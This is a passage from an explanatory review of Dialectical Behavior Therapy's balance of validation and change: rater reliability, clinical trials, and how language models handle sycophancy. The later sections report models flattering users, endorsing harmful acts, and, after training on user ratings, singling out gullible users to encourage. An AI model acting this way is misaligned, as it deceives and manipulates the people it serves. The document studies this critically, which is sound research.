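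Steil and colleagues warn that the figures in the first column are unstable because each patient contributed only two to four sessions. If a therapist was about equally balanced every week, the raters also had little real difference to detect. But the raters had trained together and discussed every fifth tape, which may have raised their agreement. They rated a specialized version of DBT, so the exact figures may not apply to the standard treatment.

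Using more raters would help. If raters' errors are independent, averaging the scores of *k* raters raises a reliability of *R* to

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

By this formula, five raters would be enough to raise the balance item from .38 to .75, and nine to raise validation from .25 to .75. *Assessing mentalization in practice*, which concerns another therapy for borderline personality disorder, shows the benefit in real ratings. Agreement on its least reliable category was .64 for a single rater and .84 for an average of three. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, and raters who learned the same rules from the same teachers may share some.

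### From sessions to single replies

A rater who scores a session adds up many small judgments, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The .93 for totals therefore doesn't measure agreement about a single reply, which research on other therapies suggests would usually be lower.

Motivational interviewing is a counseling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. In *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* (Lord, Can and colleagues, 2015), raters coded each utterance in sessions about alcohol and drug use. They generally agreed more on the tallies for a session than on individual utterances. Two raters who each count ten reflections agree perfectly on the tally, even if some of the sentences they counted were different.

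Observers can also agree less when they count specific behaviors than when they rate a session overall. In *Assessing the integrity of motivational interviewing interventions*, Moyers, Martin and colleagues studied 86 sessions on quitting smoking and found good to excellent agreement for 75% of the overall ratings but only 44% of the behavior counts.

However, raters sometimes agree more about single remarks than about whole sessions. *A bottom-up approach to assess verbal therapeutic techniques* reports on 8,717 utterances from 38 sessions of psychodynamic therapy. Average agreement was .80 for sessions and .68 for utterances, but for some techniques it was higher for utterances. Agreement on highlighting a discrepancy was .44 by session and .54 by utterance, and agreement on drawing attention to a pattern in the patient's behavior or thinking was .52 by session and .65 by utterance. Both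 techniques resemble what a DBT therapist says when pressing for change, so a rater may be able to recognize pressure in a single reply about as well as over a whole session.

Even so, these raters only had to classify the therapist's remarks, and a count of validating or irreverent remarks may be a poor measure of whether they were the right ones. Another researcher compared scores on a 97-item DBT adherence scale with minute-by-minute counts of what therapists said in 57 sessions from ten therapist-client pairs. The two measures were significantly related for problem solving, but not for validation, the warm style or irreverence. With only ten pairs, the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship.

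In the same comparison, therapists received higher adherence scores when clients behaved worse, probably because difficult clients give therapists more occasions to use DBT's strategies. The later checklist should reduce this effect by giving a point for each conditional strategy that the therapist rightly leaves out.

To test agreement on single replies directly, researchers could stop a recording just after one of the therapist's replies and have several trained raters score that reply before hearing more. At Dana's joke about the loyalty card, raters would probably split between confrontation and V3. They would probably agree more after hearing the whole session, but partly because Dana calls herself pathetic a moment later. Raters of whole sessions always have that hindsight, but Dana's therapist didn't, and neither would an overseer in Farquhar and colleagues' method.

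## Does the balance help clients?

Even perfect agreement among raters would show only that they had learned the same rules, not that the rules help clients. Evidence that DBT as a whole works wouldn't show this either, because the benefit might come from its skills classes, with validation adding little. Validation might also help even if the amount of pressure that accompanies it hardly matters. To show that the balance affects clients, researchers have to vary it or at least measure it, and few have done so.

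### DBT as a whole

DBT as a complete treatment reduces self-harm. One pooled estimate of the effect is a Hedges' *g* of −0.62, or about six-tenths of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call moderate. For adolescents, the 2026 review *Research progress on the characteristic features of non-suicidal self-injury addiction* cites meta-analyses in which DBT significantly reduced suicide attempts and other self-harm, and one that ranked DBT above medication. In the trial that Asarnow, Berk and colleagues analyzed in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Suicidal Self-Harming Youth*, adolescents also did better with DBT than with supportive therapy by the end of treatment.

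DBT doesn't help everyone, and other treatments can match it. *Contrasting Clients in Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Borderline Personality Disorder* (Burckell and McMain, 2011) cites an estimate that about 36% of people with BPD don't respond to it. The paper also describes a large Canadian trial that compared a year of DBT with general psychiatric management, which combined psychodynamic therapy and medication. Both groups improved, and they did not differ significantly on any outcome.

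The psychiatrists in that trial didn't follow Linehan's rules about when to validate and when to push for change, so those rules can't be the only way to get results like DBT's. But they specialized in BPD and may have struck a similar balance without a manual.

### How validation affects mood

In *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019) asked 52 clients how validated and invalidated they felt during sessions 3 to 7, and compared each client's sessions with their own average. Clients had less negative emotion after sessions in which they felt more validated than usual, and more after sessions in which they felt more invalidated. Neither validation nor invalidation was related to positive emotion. The link between validation and lower negative emotion was clearest in clients with many features of BPD,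 as Linehan's theory predicts.

Comparing each client with herself prevents cheerful people who rate everything highly from skewing the result. But the clients supplied both ratings, and a client whose mood had improved for some other reason might have remembered her therapist as more understanding.

Researchers at a DBT training clinic avoided this problem by having observers code the therapists' validation in 121 sessions with 35 clients. The total amount of validation was not significantly related to changes in the clients' emotions, but the level was. When therapists used more high-level validation, positive emotion rose and negative emotion fell, and the same was true of V6 alone. More low-level validation was associated with a drop in positive emotion, and more V4 with a rise in negative emotion.

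These results fit Linehan's view that higher levels are more complete, and also her warning about V4. Explaining a client's fear by what happened in her childhood reminds her of those events, which could upset her. But therapists may choose V4 because a client is already more upset than her present situation can explain, so the distress may have come before the therapist used V4.

Some of the results could also be due to chance. Six levels and two kinds of emotion allow 12 comparisons, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The chance of three or more, the number reported for V4 and V6, is only about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

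In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives validation, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. The 126 students in *The who and what of validation* listened to one script in which their mother is disappointed by their exam marks and another in which they blunder through a job interview. After each script, they rated 12 emotions, a computer identified the strongest, and a message appeared for ten seconds. Each student saw a validating message, which said that 90% of others had reported feeling similarly, and an invalidating one, which said that only 10% had.

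Students who had more trouble managing their emotions responded better to validation of shame or sadness but less well to validation of fear. Too few students had anger as their strongest emotion to draw conclusions about it. The researchers suggest that people who are ashamed feel less alone when they hear that others feel the same, while people who are afraid may take hearing this as confirmation of the danger. For people with severe trouble managing their emotions, they suggest validating shame or sadness before challenging it, but moving more directly to challenge or exposure when the emotion is fear.

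That advice would be useful if it held up in therapy, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Students moved a dial between 0 (very negative) and 9 (very positive) to show how they felt. The average rating hardly changed after validation, from 4.07 to 4.21, but rose from 4.34 to 5.46 after *invalidation*. The feedback was a percentage on a screen, which evidently doesn't affect people as a dismissive therapist would. The researchers wonder whether the invalidating message surprised or interested the students. Some may have been pleased to learn that their reaction was unusual.

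The researchers also summarize earlier experiments with longer exchanges. In one, students who received invalidating remarks during a stressful math task became more upset, and their heart rates rose. Those who received validating ones reported no significant change in negative emotion, but their heart rates fell. In another, validation had no more effect than a neutral response, while invalidation raised people's heart rates. In a third, people taking a pain test worried less after validating responses than after invalidating ones, but we can't tell from that comparison alone whether validation helped or invalidation hurt.

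Overall, these experiments give stronger evidence that invalidation harms people than that validation helps them. If the same is true in therapy, a therapist who can press for change without belittling the client may need to validate less than Linehan thought.

### Feeling better and getting better

A client's mood at the end of a session is a poor measure of her progress. She may be more upset after a useful exposure session than when she arrived, and she may feel much better after a session that didn't help her.

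*Differential Therapeutic Responses to DBT Skills Training and Validation* is a therapist's account of a single client, Teresa. When the therapist suggested ways to solve her problems, she sank back in her chair and seemed to wait politely for him to finish. Nine months into treatment, he asked if she ever felt that nothing would get better, and so kept trying to fix things until she wanted to give up. "YEAH!" she answered, then sat back and began to breathe more slowly. She had attended about half her sessions until then, but she rarely missed one afterward.

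The therapist had been using validation and problem solving together, and he concluded that Teresa responded to the validation. She felt relieved and her attendance improved, but her main problems weren't solved. He writes that she "has continued to struggle mightily" with frightening physical symptoms, past trauma and finding work. One therapist's recollection also can't show what caused her improvement.

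### Therapists adapt to their clients

*An Examination of Observer-Rated Validation and Invalidation* (2016), an Ohio State University dissertation, tracked depression from session to session in 62 client-therapist pairs at three training clinics. Among the DBT therapists, more validation predicted more depression at the next session, after accounting for the client's previous symptoms. Invalidation also predicted more depression, and did so across all three clinics.

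Validation may have made the DBT clients more depressed, perhaps by keeping their attention on how bad they felt. But therapists also adjust how much they validate to how the client seems. If a client arrives after a terrible week, a good therapist will probably validate more, and the client may still feel the effects of that week at the next session. The researcher controlled for the client's previous symptoms, but a single depression score wouldn't capture everything the therapist noticed.

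The dissertation has direct evidence that therapists were more validating with clients who were less sociable and less goal-directed, and more invalidating with clients who were impulsive or had more features of BPD. So therapists were more invalidating with the clients Linehan thought invalidation harmed most.

A simple model shows how much this can distort a correlation. Suppose each unit of validation *v* improves a client's outcome *y* by *b*, and each unit of severity *s* worsens it by *c*:

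*y* = *bv* − *cs*

If therapists give validation in proportion to severity, so that *v* = *ks*, then *s* = *v*/*k* and

*y* = (*b* − *c*/*k*)*v*

With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *k* = 1, this becomes *y* = −*v*. The clients who receive the most validation do worst, even though the validation helped them. If therapists responded twice as strongly to severity (*k* = 2), every client would have the same outcome and validation would seem to have no effect.

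Correlations between pressure and outcome have the same problem. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome and the therapeutic alliance*, a systematic review covering many kinds of therapy, cites a study in which therapists used challenge and interpretation more often in cases that ended badly. The correlations, between .16 and .19, would account for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. The review also cites findings of worse results when therapists exercised a lot of control, especially late in therapy.

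Those therapists may have pushed too hard, or they may have been responding to a lack of progress. A therapist has more reason to challenge a client who isn't improving, and to take charge when therapy is nearly over and little has changed.

Benitez and colleagues compared each client with herself, which removes the effect of stable differences in severity between clients but not the effect of an unusually bad week. Random assignment deals with both because chance decides which treatment a client receives.

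### Trials that removed part of the treatment

*Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (Linehan et al., 2002) comes closest to a randomized test of the balance. The 23 women in this trial had BPD and were dependent on heroin. Eleven received DBT. The other 12 took part in 12-step programs and received Comprehensive Validation Therapy, which used DBT's main acceptance strategies. Psychiatric Times describes the validation therapy as based purely on acceptance, with no direct emphasis on changing behavior. Both groups also took a replacement opiate three times a week.

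| Outcome | DBT | Validation plus 12-step |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in treatment for the full year | 7 of 11 (64%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Earlier reduction continued | Rose significantly |
| Opiate-positive urine tests four months after treatment | 27% | 33% |
| Accuracy of clients' own reports of opiate use | Higher | Lower |

The dropout result in the first row is unfavorable to DBT. Linehan's early clients had objected to therapy that only accepted them, but everyone in this validation group stayed for a year. All four dropouts were in the DBT group, which would happen only about 4% of the time if treatment had no effect on dropout. DBT's pressure for change may have driven some of these women away.

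The DBT group, however, maintained its reduction in drug use, while the validation group lost some of its progress without leaving therapy. This looks like what worried Linehan, that clients would keep coming to a therapy that suits them while the problem that brought them there got worse. The women's own reports of drug use were also less accurate in the validation group.

The trial included so few women that neither result is reliable, and four months after treatment the two groups had similar drug-test results. The validation group was under some pressure to change too, because 12-step programs encourage members to give up drugs completely. DBT also included skills training, which could explain its advantage even if the balance contributed nothing. Because no group received pressure without validation, the trial couldn't test the half of Linehan's argument that came from her first failure.

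In a larger trial, DBT did better than therapy by experts in the community. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* explains that this result can't be credited to DBT's methods alone, because the groups also differed in the amount of treatment, the therapists' supervision, how much empathy and validation clients received, and the researchers' allegiance to DBT.

In *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk in Individuals With Borderline Personality Disorder* (2015), Linehan, Korslund and colleagues tested which parts of DBT matter by randomly assigning 99 women to one of three versions. The first was standard DBT. The second kept the individual therapist but replaced the skills group with an activities group, and barred the therapist from teaching DBT skills. The third kept the skills group but replaced the individual therapist with a case manager,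 who helped with crises and practical problems.

Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups. Among the women who still harmed themselves without intending to die, those who had no skills training did so more often during the treatment year than those in the other two groups. In the group without skills training, 48% dropped out, compared with 24% in standard DBT.

The case-manager version is the most relevant to the balance, because most of Linehan's rules about validating and pressing for change are for the individual therapist. Replacing that therapist with a case manager did not significantly increase suicide attempts or self-harm. This counts somewhat against the idea that DBT works because of an individual therapist's moment-to-moment balance.

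This evidence isn't decisive, however. Every group received some mixture of acceptance and change, since DBT skills trainers also validate clients and use dialectical strategies, and the case managers built on clients' strengths while helping them solve problems. The trial also had only 33 women in each group. The researchers designed it to have an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile one.

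### Friendly and in charge

Shearin and Linehan looked more directly at the balance in 1992 by asking clients and therapists to rate each other every week. Huggett, Gooding and colleagues describe the method in *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences* (2022). Four women with BPD attended up to 31 weekly sessions over seven months with graduate students in psychology or nursing. The women recorded their suicidal thoughts and behavior on daily diary cards. The weekly questionnaire described people's behavior toward each other on two dimensions, from hostile to friendly and from controlling to leaving the other person free.

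Writers on DBT usually cite the study as evidence that suicidal behavior fell more when therapists balanced acceptance and change than when they relied on one or the other. That would directly support Linehan's central idea, but the study had only four clients. Many weeks of ratings make the pattern in each client clearer, but they don't show whether other clients would respond the same way. The questionnaire also recorded how clients perceived their therapists, not which techniques the therapists used. A client who feels desperate may see the same therapist differently from one week to the next. Huggett and colleagues mention a link between suicidal experiences and how warm a client found her therapist the following week.

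In *Treatment differences in the therapeutic relationship and introject*, Bedics, Atkins and colleagues (2011) used the same type of questionnaire in a two-year trial of DBT. The main result, cited by Prada and colleagues among others, was that DBT clients who saw their therapists as affirming and protecting reported less self-injury. On this questionnaire, affirming means being friendly and leaving the other person free, while protecting means being friendly and taking some control. A therapist who does both sounds much like the one Linehan described, who accepts a client's feelings and still tells her to message the group leader.

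However, both ratings include friendliness, so warmth alone might explain the result. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a client who is hurting herself less may find it easier to see her therapist as affirming.

Huggett and colleagues' wider review makes this reverse explanation somewhat less likely. Across 19 studies of various therapies, clients who thought early on that they had a strong working relationship with their therapist tended to have fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts later. Earlier suicidal experiences were not clearly linked to how strong the relationship became. But many things besides balance can lead to a good working relationship.

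### Following the manual

The best evidence that Linehan's rules help clients is about the rules as a whole. Researchers combined six clinical trials in which trained observers had rated how closely 83 therapists followed the rules during 1,262 sessions with 288 clients, and examined what happened after each rating. Higher adherence predicted fewer suicide attempts and less dropout. The link with dropout was strongest for clients who were also dependent on opioids, a group that left DBT more often than validation therapy in a 2002 study. Higher adherence also predicted fewer hospital stays, but only for community therapists and in groups that included clients who were neither suicidal nor harming themselves.

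The researchers also tested the reverse relationship and found that clients who harmed themselves more often, or who were functioning worse, later received more adherent therapy. Therapists may be tempted to relax and chat when a client is doing fairly well.

In the simple model above, this kind of adaptation makes a helpful treatment look worse than it is, because clients with poorer prospects get more of the treatment. Adherence predicted fewer suicide attempts anyway, so adaptation to severity is unlikely to explain the result, though other kinds of adaptation might. Adherent sessions are easier to deliver to clients who are committed to therapy, and these clients may be less likely to attempt suicide whatever the therapist does. Therapists who follow the manual closely may also be more conscientious in other ways, such as returning calls promptly.

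Even if adherence prevents suicide attempts, the balance may not be the reason. A therapist can raise the total adherence score by assessing suicide risk properly as well as by validating at the right moment, and suicide assessment and planning are at least as plausible a cause of fewer attempts. Researchers could separate the two by testing whether balance scores predict later attempts among sessions with equally good suicide assessment. They would need many sessions from each client or several raters for each session, because Steil and colleagues' raters agreed poorly on balance from one session to the next.

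### What clients say, and how they withdraw

In *Patient perspectives on non-response to psychotherapy for borderline personality disorder*, a qualitative study from 2023, patients whom therapy had not helped wanted something close to Linehan's balance. They wanted the therapist to accept that their behavior could result from their situation, "while still gently pushing me to change". They valued validation that considered their particular history, and disliked being treated as a diagnosis.

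*The influence of therapist actions, strategies and qualities on change processes* (2026) reports similar views about therapies for eating disorders. Participants said that the therapist's manner affected how they responded to the tasks of therapy. When therapists lacked the helpful manner, participants often described giving up, becoming angry or being harmed. This supports Linehan's view that clients can make better use of pressure from someone who accepts them. But people don't always know what helped them, and someone who remembers a therapy as a failure may also remember the therapist as colder than they were.

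Recordings can show some of what clients do when the relationship with the therapist is strained. *Rupture-Resolution Processes in Early Treatment for Borderline Personality Disorder* (Boritz, 2018) describes a study of the early sessions of six DBT clients. Those who later failed to recover had withdrawn from the therapist more often, for instance by going quiet instead of complaining. For clients who recovered, repairing a strain well in one session made withdrawal less likely in the next. For the others, withdrawal persisted however well the previous session had gone.

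Linehan told therapists to validate more with clients who withdraw. These results suggest she was right to worry about those clients, but they don't show that more validation would have helped. The clients who didn't recover kept withdrawing even after apparent repairs, so some may have needed something else.

Researchers who analyzed recorded sessions from a trial of DBT for substance use came closer to identifying a helpful mixture of acceptance and change. Four things seemed to help clients use less: less avoidance of painful experience, a strong relationship with the therapist, self-validation and confidence in one's own ability, and dialectical thinking. The list includes both acceptance and change, but the researchers chose it by watching sessions of a treatment designed around both.

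### Does irreverence help?

No study in this literature measures the effect of irreverence alone. Adherence totals combine it with dozens of other strategies, the 2002 trial compared two whole treatments, and research on therapists' challenges includes many remarks that are direct but not irreverent. Clients' requests for a *gentle* push are, if anything, slight evidence against irreverence, though clients may not ask for a remark meant to surprise them.

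A researcher could test irreverence with the kind of live supervision that Geisser studied, in which a supervisor sends the therapist advice during the session. When the supervisor judged that therapist and client were stuck, a computer would randomly select a plain or an irreverent reply for the therapist to try. The therapist could refuse a reply that seemed unsafe. Random selection would prevent the therapist's annoyance or the client's condition from determining who got the irreverent reply. The researcher would have to follow each client for several weeks, because whether a client laughs or takes offense at the comment about forty companies may not show whether they will send the application.

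## How do language models handle validation and challenge now?

A chatbot can repeat either of Linehan's early failures, by going along with whatever a distressed user says or by correcting the user while ignoring how they feel. Current models mostly make the first mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. But a single instruction to put accuracy first makes the second much more common.

### How often models take the user's side

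*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with human-written replies. Its test, ELEPHANT, uses a judge model to check whether a reply protects the user's self-image.

| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures and sympathizes without criticizing | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
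| Suggests only coping or reflection, nothing that would change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

They also used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided against the poster, the models sided with the poster 42% of the time on average.

The first row of the table isn't necessarily a fault by DBT's standards. A DBT therapist has to validate in every session, and strangers giving advice online are not a model of good therapy. The last row is more worrying. One user had fallen several times while longboarding, had nearly been hit by a car, and wanted to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser replied that the user sounded like "a normal healthy person" and that fear was a good ally.

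The human reply is level 5 validation (V5) because it tells the user that the fear fits the facts. GPT-4o's reply sounds supportive, but it accepts the user's view of the problem and treats a reasonable fear as a defect to fix. This invalidates the fear, which was the part of the user's reaction that made the most sense.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects users. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did, and they endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

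The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticize their actions. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

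Even so, people rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. The clients Dimeff and Linehan described also rewarded their therapists for the wrong things.

One of the experiments also varied the style of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement changed people's judgment, but style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. DBT relies on much the same distinction between warmth and endorsement, since a therapist can be warm toward a client without endorsing what the client did.

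The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. If a chatbot validates a user's hurt and says nothing about what the user did, the user may well take that as approval too, so the chatbot may have to state its disagreement openly.

### Separating sympathy from giving in

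Those two studies used models that developers have since replaced. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and scored sycophancy and validation separately. They based their account of validation partly on Linehan's 1997 chapter and criticized ELEPHANT for counting warranted sympathy as a failure.

In their running example, a frustrated team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead insists without offering new evidence, the model should hold its position. If the team lead shares a message in which the colleague admits to missing the deadline on purpose, the model should change its mind.

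Each test conversation has five messages from a simulated user, who keeps pressing, and five replies. A judge model scores the whole conversation twice on a scale from 1 (pass) to 4. For sycophancy, it finds the sentence most favorable to the user's side and checks what would change without it. For validation, it ignores the warm words and checks whether the rest of the reply addresses this person specifically. The second test would catch stock sympathy attached to generic advice, which DBT wouldn't count as validation either.

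On a held-out set, the judge's agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was .63 for sycophancy and .66 for validation, which is about as well as people agreed with each other.

The researchers ran the models with a standard instruction and with one to prioritize accuracy. For four models, they also wrote an instruction asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. For two of these models, the table gives the percentage of conversations that failed.

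| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: poor validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

With the standard instruction, seven of the eight models rarely failed at validation. The eighth, Grok 4.6, failed in 26.4% of conversations but had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 26.2%. When told to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic and worse at validation, and about half of the new validation failures were severe. Pressing for the truth without acknowledging the person resembles how Linehan's clients experienced her first therapy.

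The third instruction shows that a model can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers adjusted the instruction by hand until it did well on their own test. The failure rates also overstate how often models give in during ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had already failed.

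Sycophancy appeared after the model's first reply in 94% of the failures, so a test that scored only that reply would miss those cases.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be a poor DBT therapist. The validation rules require it to acknowledge what the user said, describe it accurately and respect the user's choices. A brief, accurate acknowledgment (roughly V1 and V2) is enough. The rules don't require the model to explain why a reaction makes sense (V4 and V5) or to treat the user as someone who can hear an honest response (V6). The low failure rates therefore show that models acknowledge feelings, which is the easier part of validation.

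Under the rules on sycophancy, a model should stand firm when the user pushes, but it never has to raise something the user is avoiding. The rule about choices could penalize DBT, because a model fails if it keeps insisting after the user declines or makes further help conditional on the user doing as it says. In DBT, however, Harned and colleagues want a therapist to persist when a client refuses a task, and Dana's treatment will end if she misses a fourth group.

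### Approval in training, and what developers changed

These habits come at least partly from training. Cheng and colleagues found that in the human preference datasets they examined, which developers use to train models, the preferred replies tended to show the same sycophantic behaviors. Training directly on users' ratings can make models much more sycophantic, as Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 with their simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

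The trained model used hints in users' backgrounds to identify those it could safely encourage, such as a description implying that a user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. A therapist who did this would fail the clients who most needed someone to disagree with them. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

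Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The company believes that this reward and the update's other changes, including those to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, and says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if users like the model.

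Anthropic changed how it trains Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used an automatic classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. People were also more likely to push back in conversations about relationships than in those about other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

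The researchers then invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back in the same ways. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. A DBT-based training signal would need much the same setup.

Anthropic tested the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, on real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. The model had to continue them as though the earlier replies were its own. It was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement.

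In one of the conversations, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A DBT therapist would recognize this way of separating a behavior from the feelings behind it.

Anthropic's comparison measured sycophancy but not coldness, so it can't show whether Opus 4.7 became less sympathetic. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, failed at validation in only 1.8% of conversations under the standard instruction, which is somewhat reassuring.

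### Prompting a model to follow a therapy

A model acting as a therapist has to choose what to do next as well as avoid sycophancy. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) found that models were better at answering questions about cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) than at applying it. Four small models scored between 75% and 96% on multiple-choice questions from CBT licensing exams. The highest-scoring model relied on validation in two-thirds of its replies and used probing questions in only 7%, and experts rated its replies the least effective.

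The researchers also illustrate the opposite fault, solving the problem too soon. They gave the same opening message to GPT-5.3 and to Ash, the mental-health chatbot that Zhu and colleagues studied. GPT-5.3 replied, "It just means you've learned to protect others," and offered to break the problem down together. Ash asked what made the user feel certain. GPT-5.3 attempted V3 or V4 with almost no evidence and presented its guess as fact. Asking first is safer, though one pair of replies can't show how either system usually behaves.

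To get models to apply their knowledge, the researchers had three models each draft three replies to every message from a simulated client. One draft validated the client's feelings, another questioned the belief behind them, and the third suggested a different way of seeing the situation. The model then scored its drafts and sent the best. Each model produced 140 replies this way.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all three models remained biased toward validation. Their counts support this for two of the models, which chose validation 90 and 115 times. The third, Gemma 3, chose validation only 30 times and questioning 109 times. But expert reviewers who read a sample of the conversations saw strong validation in Gemma 3's replies more often than strong questioning (64% of ratings versus 53%). With GPT-OSS, which had labeled most of its replies as validation, the reviewers saw more questioning.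 Evidently, a model's own label doesn't reliably predict what readers will find in its reply.

Part of the trouble may be that each draft had to follow only one strategy. A therapist often does two things in one turn. Dana's therapist, for example, validated her dread and then asked about Tuesday. If a reply opens with sympathy and ends with a question, either label could be right.

The researchers measured how much their method changed each reply with a formula:

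*F* = *w*Δ² / (*d* + ε)

Here *w* is the weight the model gave to its chosen strategy, Δ is the change in how close the reply is in meaning to the user's message, *d* is the reply's distance from the model's usual replies, and ε allows for variation due to the wording of the instructions. *F* averaged between 1.2% and 1.3%, which they interpret as a small effect. But squaring Δ makes even a noticeable change look small. With *w* = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and *d* + ε = 0.4, *F* is 1.25%, and Δ was typically about 0.1 when Mistral asked a question. The formula also treats movement toward and away from the user's message the same, so it can't show whether a reply improved.

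### Training a model to follow a therapy

Training may change a model's behavior more than prompting does. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained a very small model to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people relate differently to painful thoughts instead of trying to get rid of them. Another model wrote 100 practice sessions, and Tahir kept the best 50.

One version of the small model learned by imitating these sessions. Another was trained with ORPO, which teaches a model both to imitate and to favor better replies over worse ones. Each version then held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a judge model rated the transcripts for empathy and for fidelity, the therapy's equivalent of DBT adherence. The original model scored about 26 or 27 on fidelity, the imitating version 22, and the ORPO version 29.5. The imitating version's score rose to 25 when it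 wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The ORPO version did equally well with or without this step.

Training by imitation made the model worse than no training, which fits the idea that a therapist's phrases are of little use without knowing when to say them. But the judge was a fine-tuned copy of the model that had written the practice sessions, so it may have favored its own style. Its ratings of empathy also correlated between .84 and .87 with three of its ratings of fidelity, so they would be poor at identifying a therapist who was warm but never pressed for change.

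Tahir considered reinforcement learning with judge models supplying the reward, but dropped it after repeated training failures. Tahir cites the model's small size, the cost, and the difficulty of designing a reward that rises gradually as replies improve. The method compares several replies to the same message, so the model can't learn from them if the judge gives them all the same score. A larger model would solve the size problem, but training it would still require a judge that can tell a slightly better reply from a slightly worse one.

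*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well existing judges and other reward models (models that supply a training signal) can do this in CBT. Its 118 cases, of six sessions each, come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association and DiaCBT, a collection of synthetic counseling dialogues. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, the benchmark gives a reward model summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, along with the latest exchanges. The reward model must choose the counselor's original reply over one or more replies that a language model deliberately wrote with a subtle fault. Leading reward models were often inconsistent, and those with better scores tended to select better replies when used to guide a counseling model.

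Three licensed CBT practitioners chose between the replies in 200 of the pairs, and all three agreed 84% of the time. Sinha and colleagues' reviewers agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether to keep a model's chosen reply or replace it with another of its drafts. Both results are plausible because one reply in each benchmark pair has a built-in fault, such as devaluing the client, while Sinha and colleagues' reviewers had to choose among three legitimate strategies. Deciding whether to validate or challenge a client is also usually a choice between legitimate strategies.

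Zhou and colleagues took their examples of therapist faults from a list of 21 negative experiences that therapy clients have reported. Not being listened to is clearly a fault, but the list also includes unpleasant feelings during therapy and fear of the process. Exposure and confrontation can cause both even when a therapist uses them correctly, so a reward model that learned to penalize everything on the list might also penalize these techniques.

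## Which DBT rules could be scored one reply at a time?

A judge model that followed DBT's own rules would have less reason to penalize exposure and confrontation, because those rules sometimes require them. But it can apply a rule to a single reply only if it has the facts the rule depends on. Some faults are clear from the reply itself, while others depend on what the client said a minute earlier, how the rest of the session went, or something nobody mentioned in the conversation.

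### What the judge has to see

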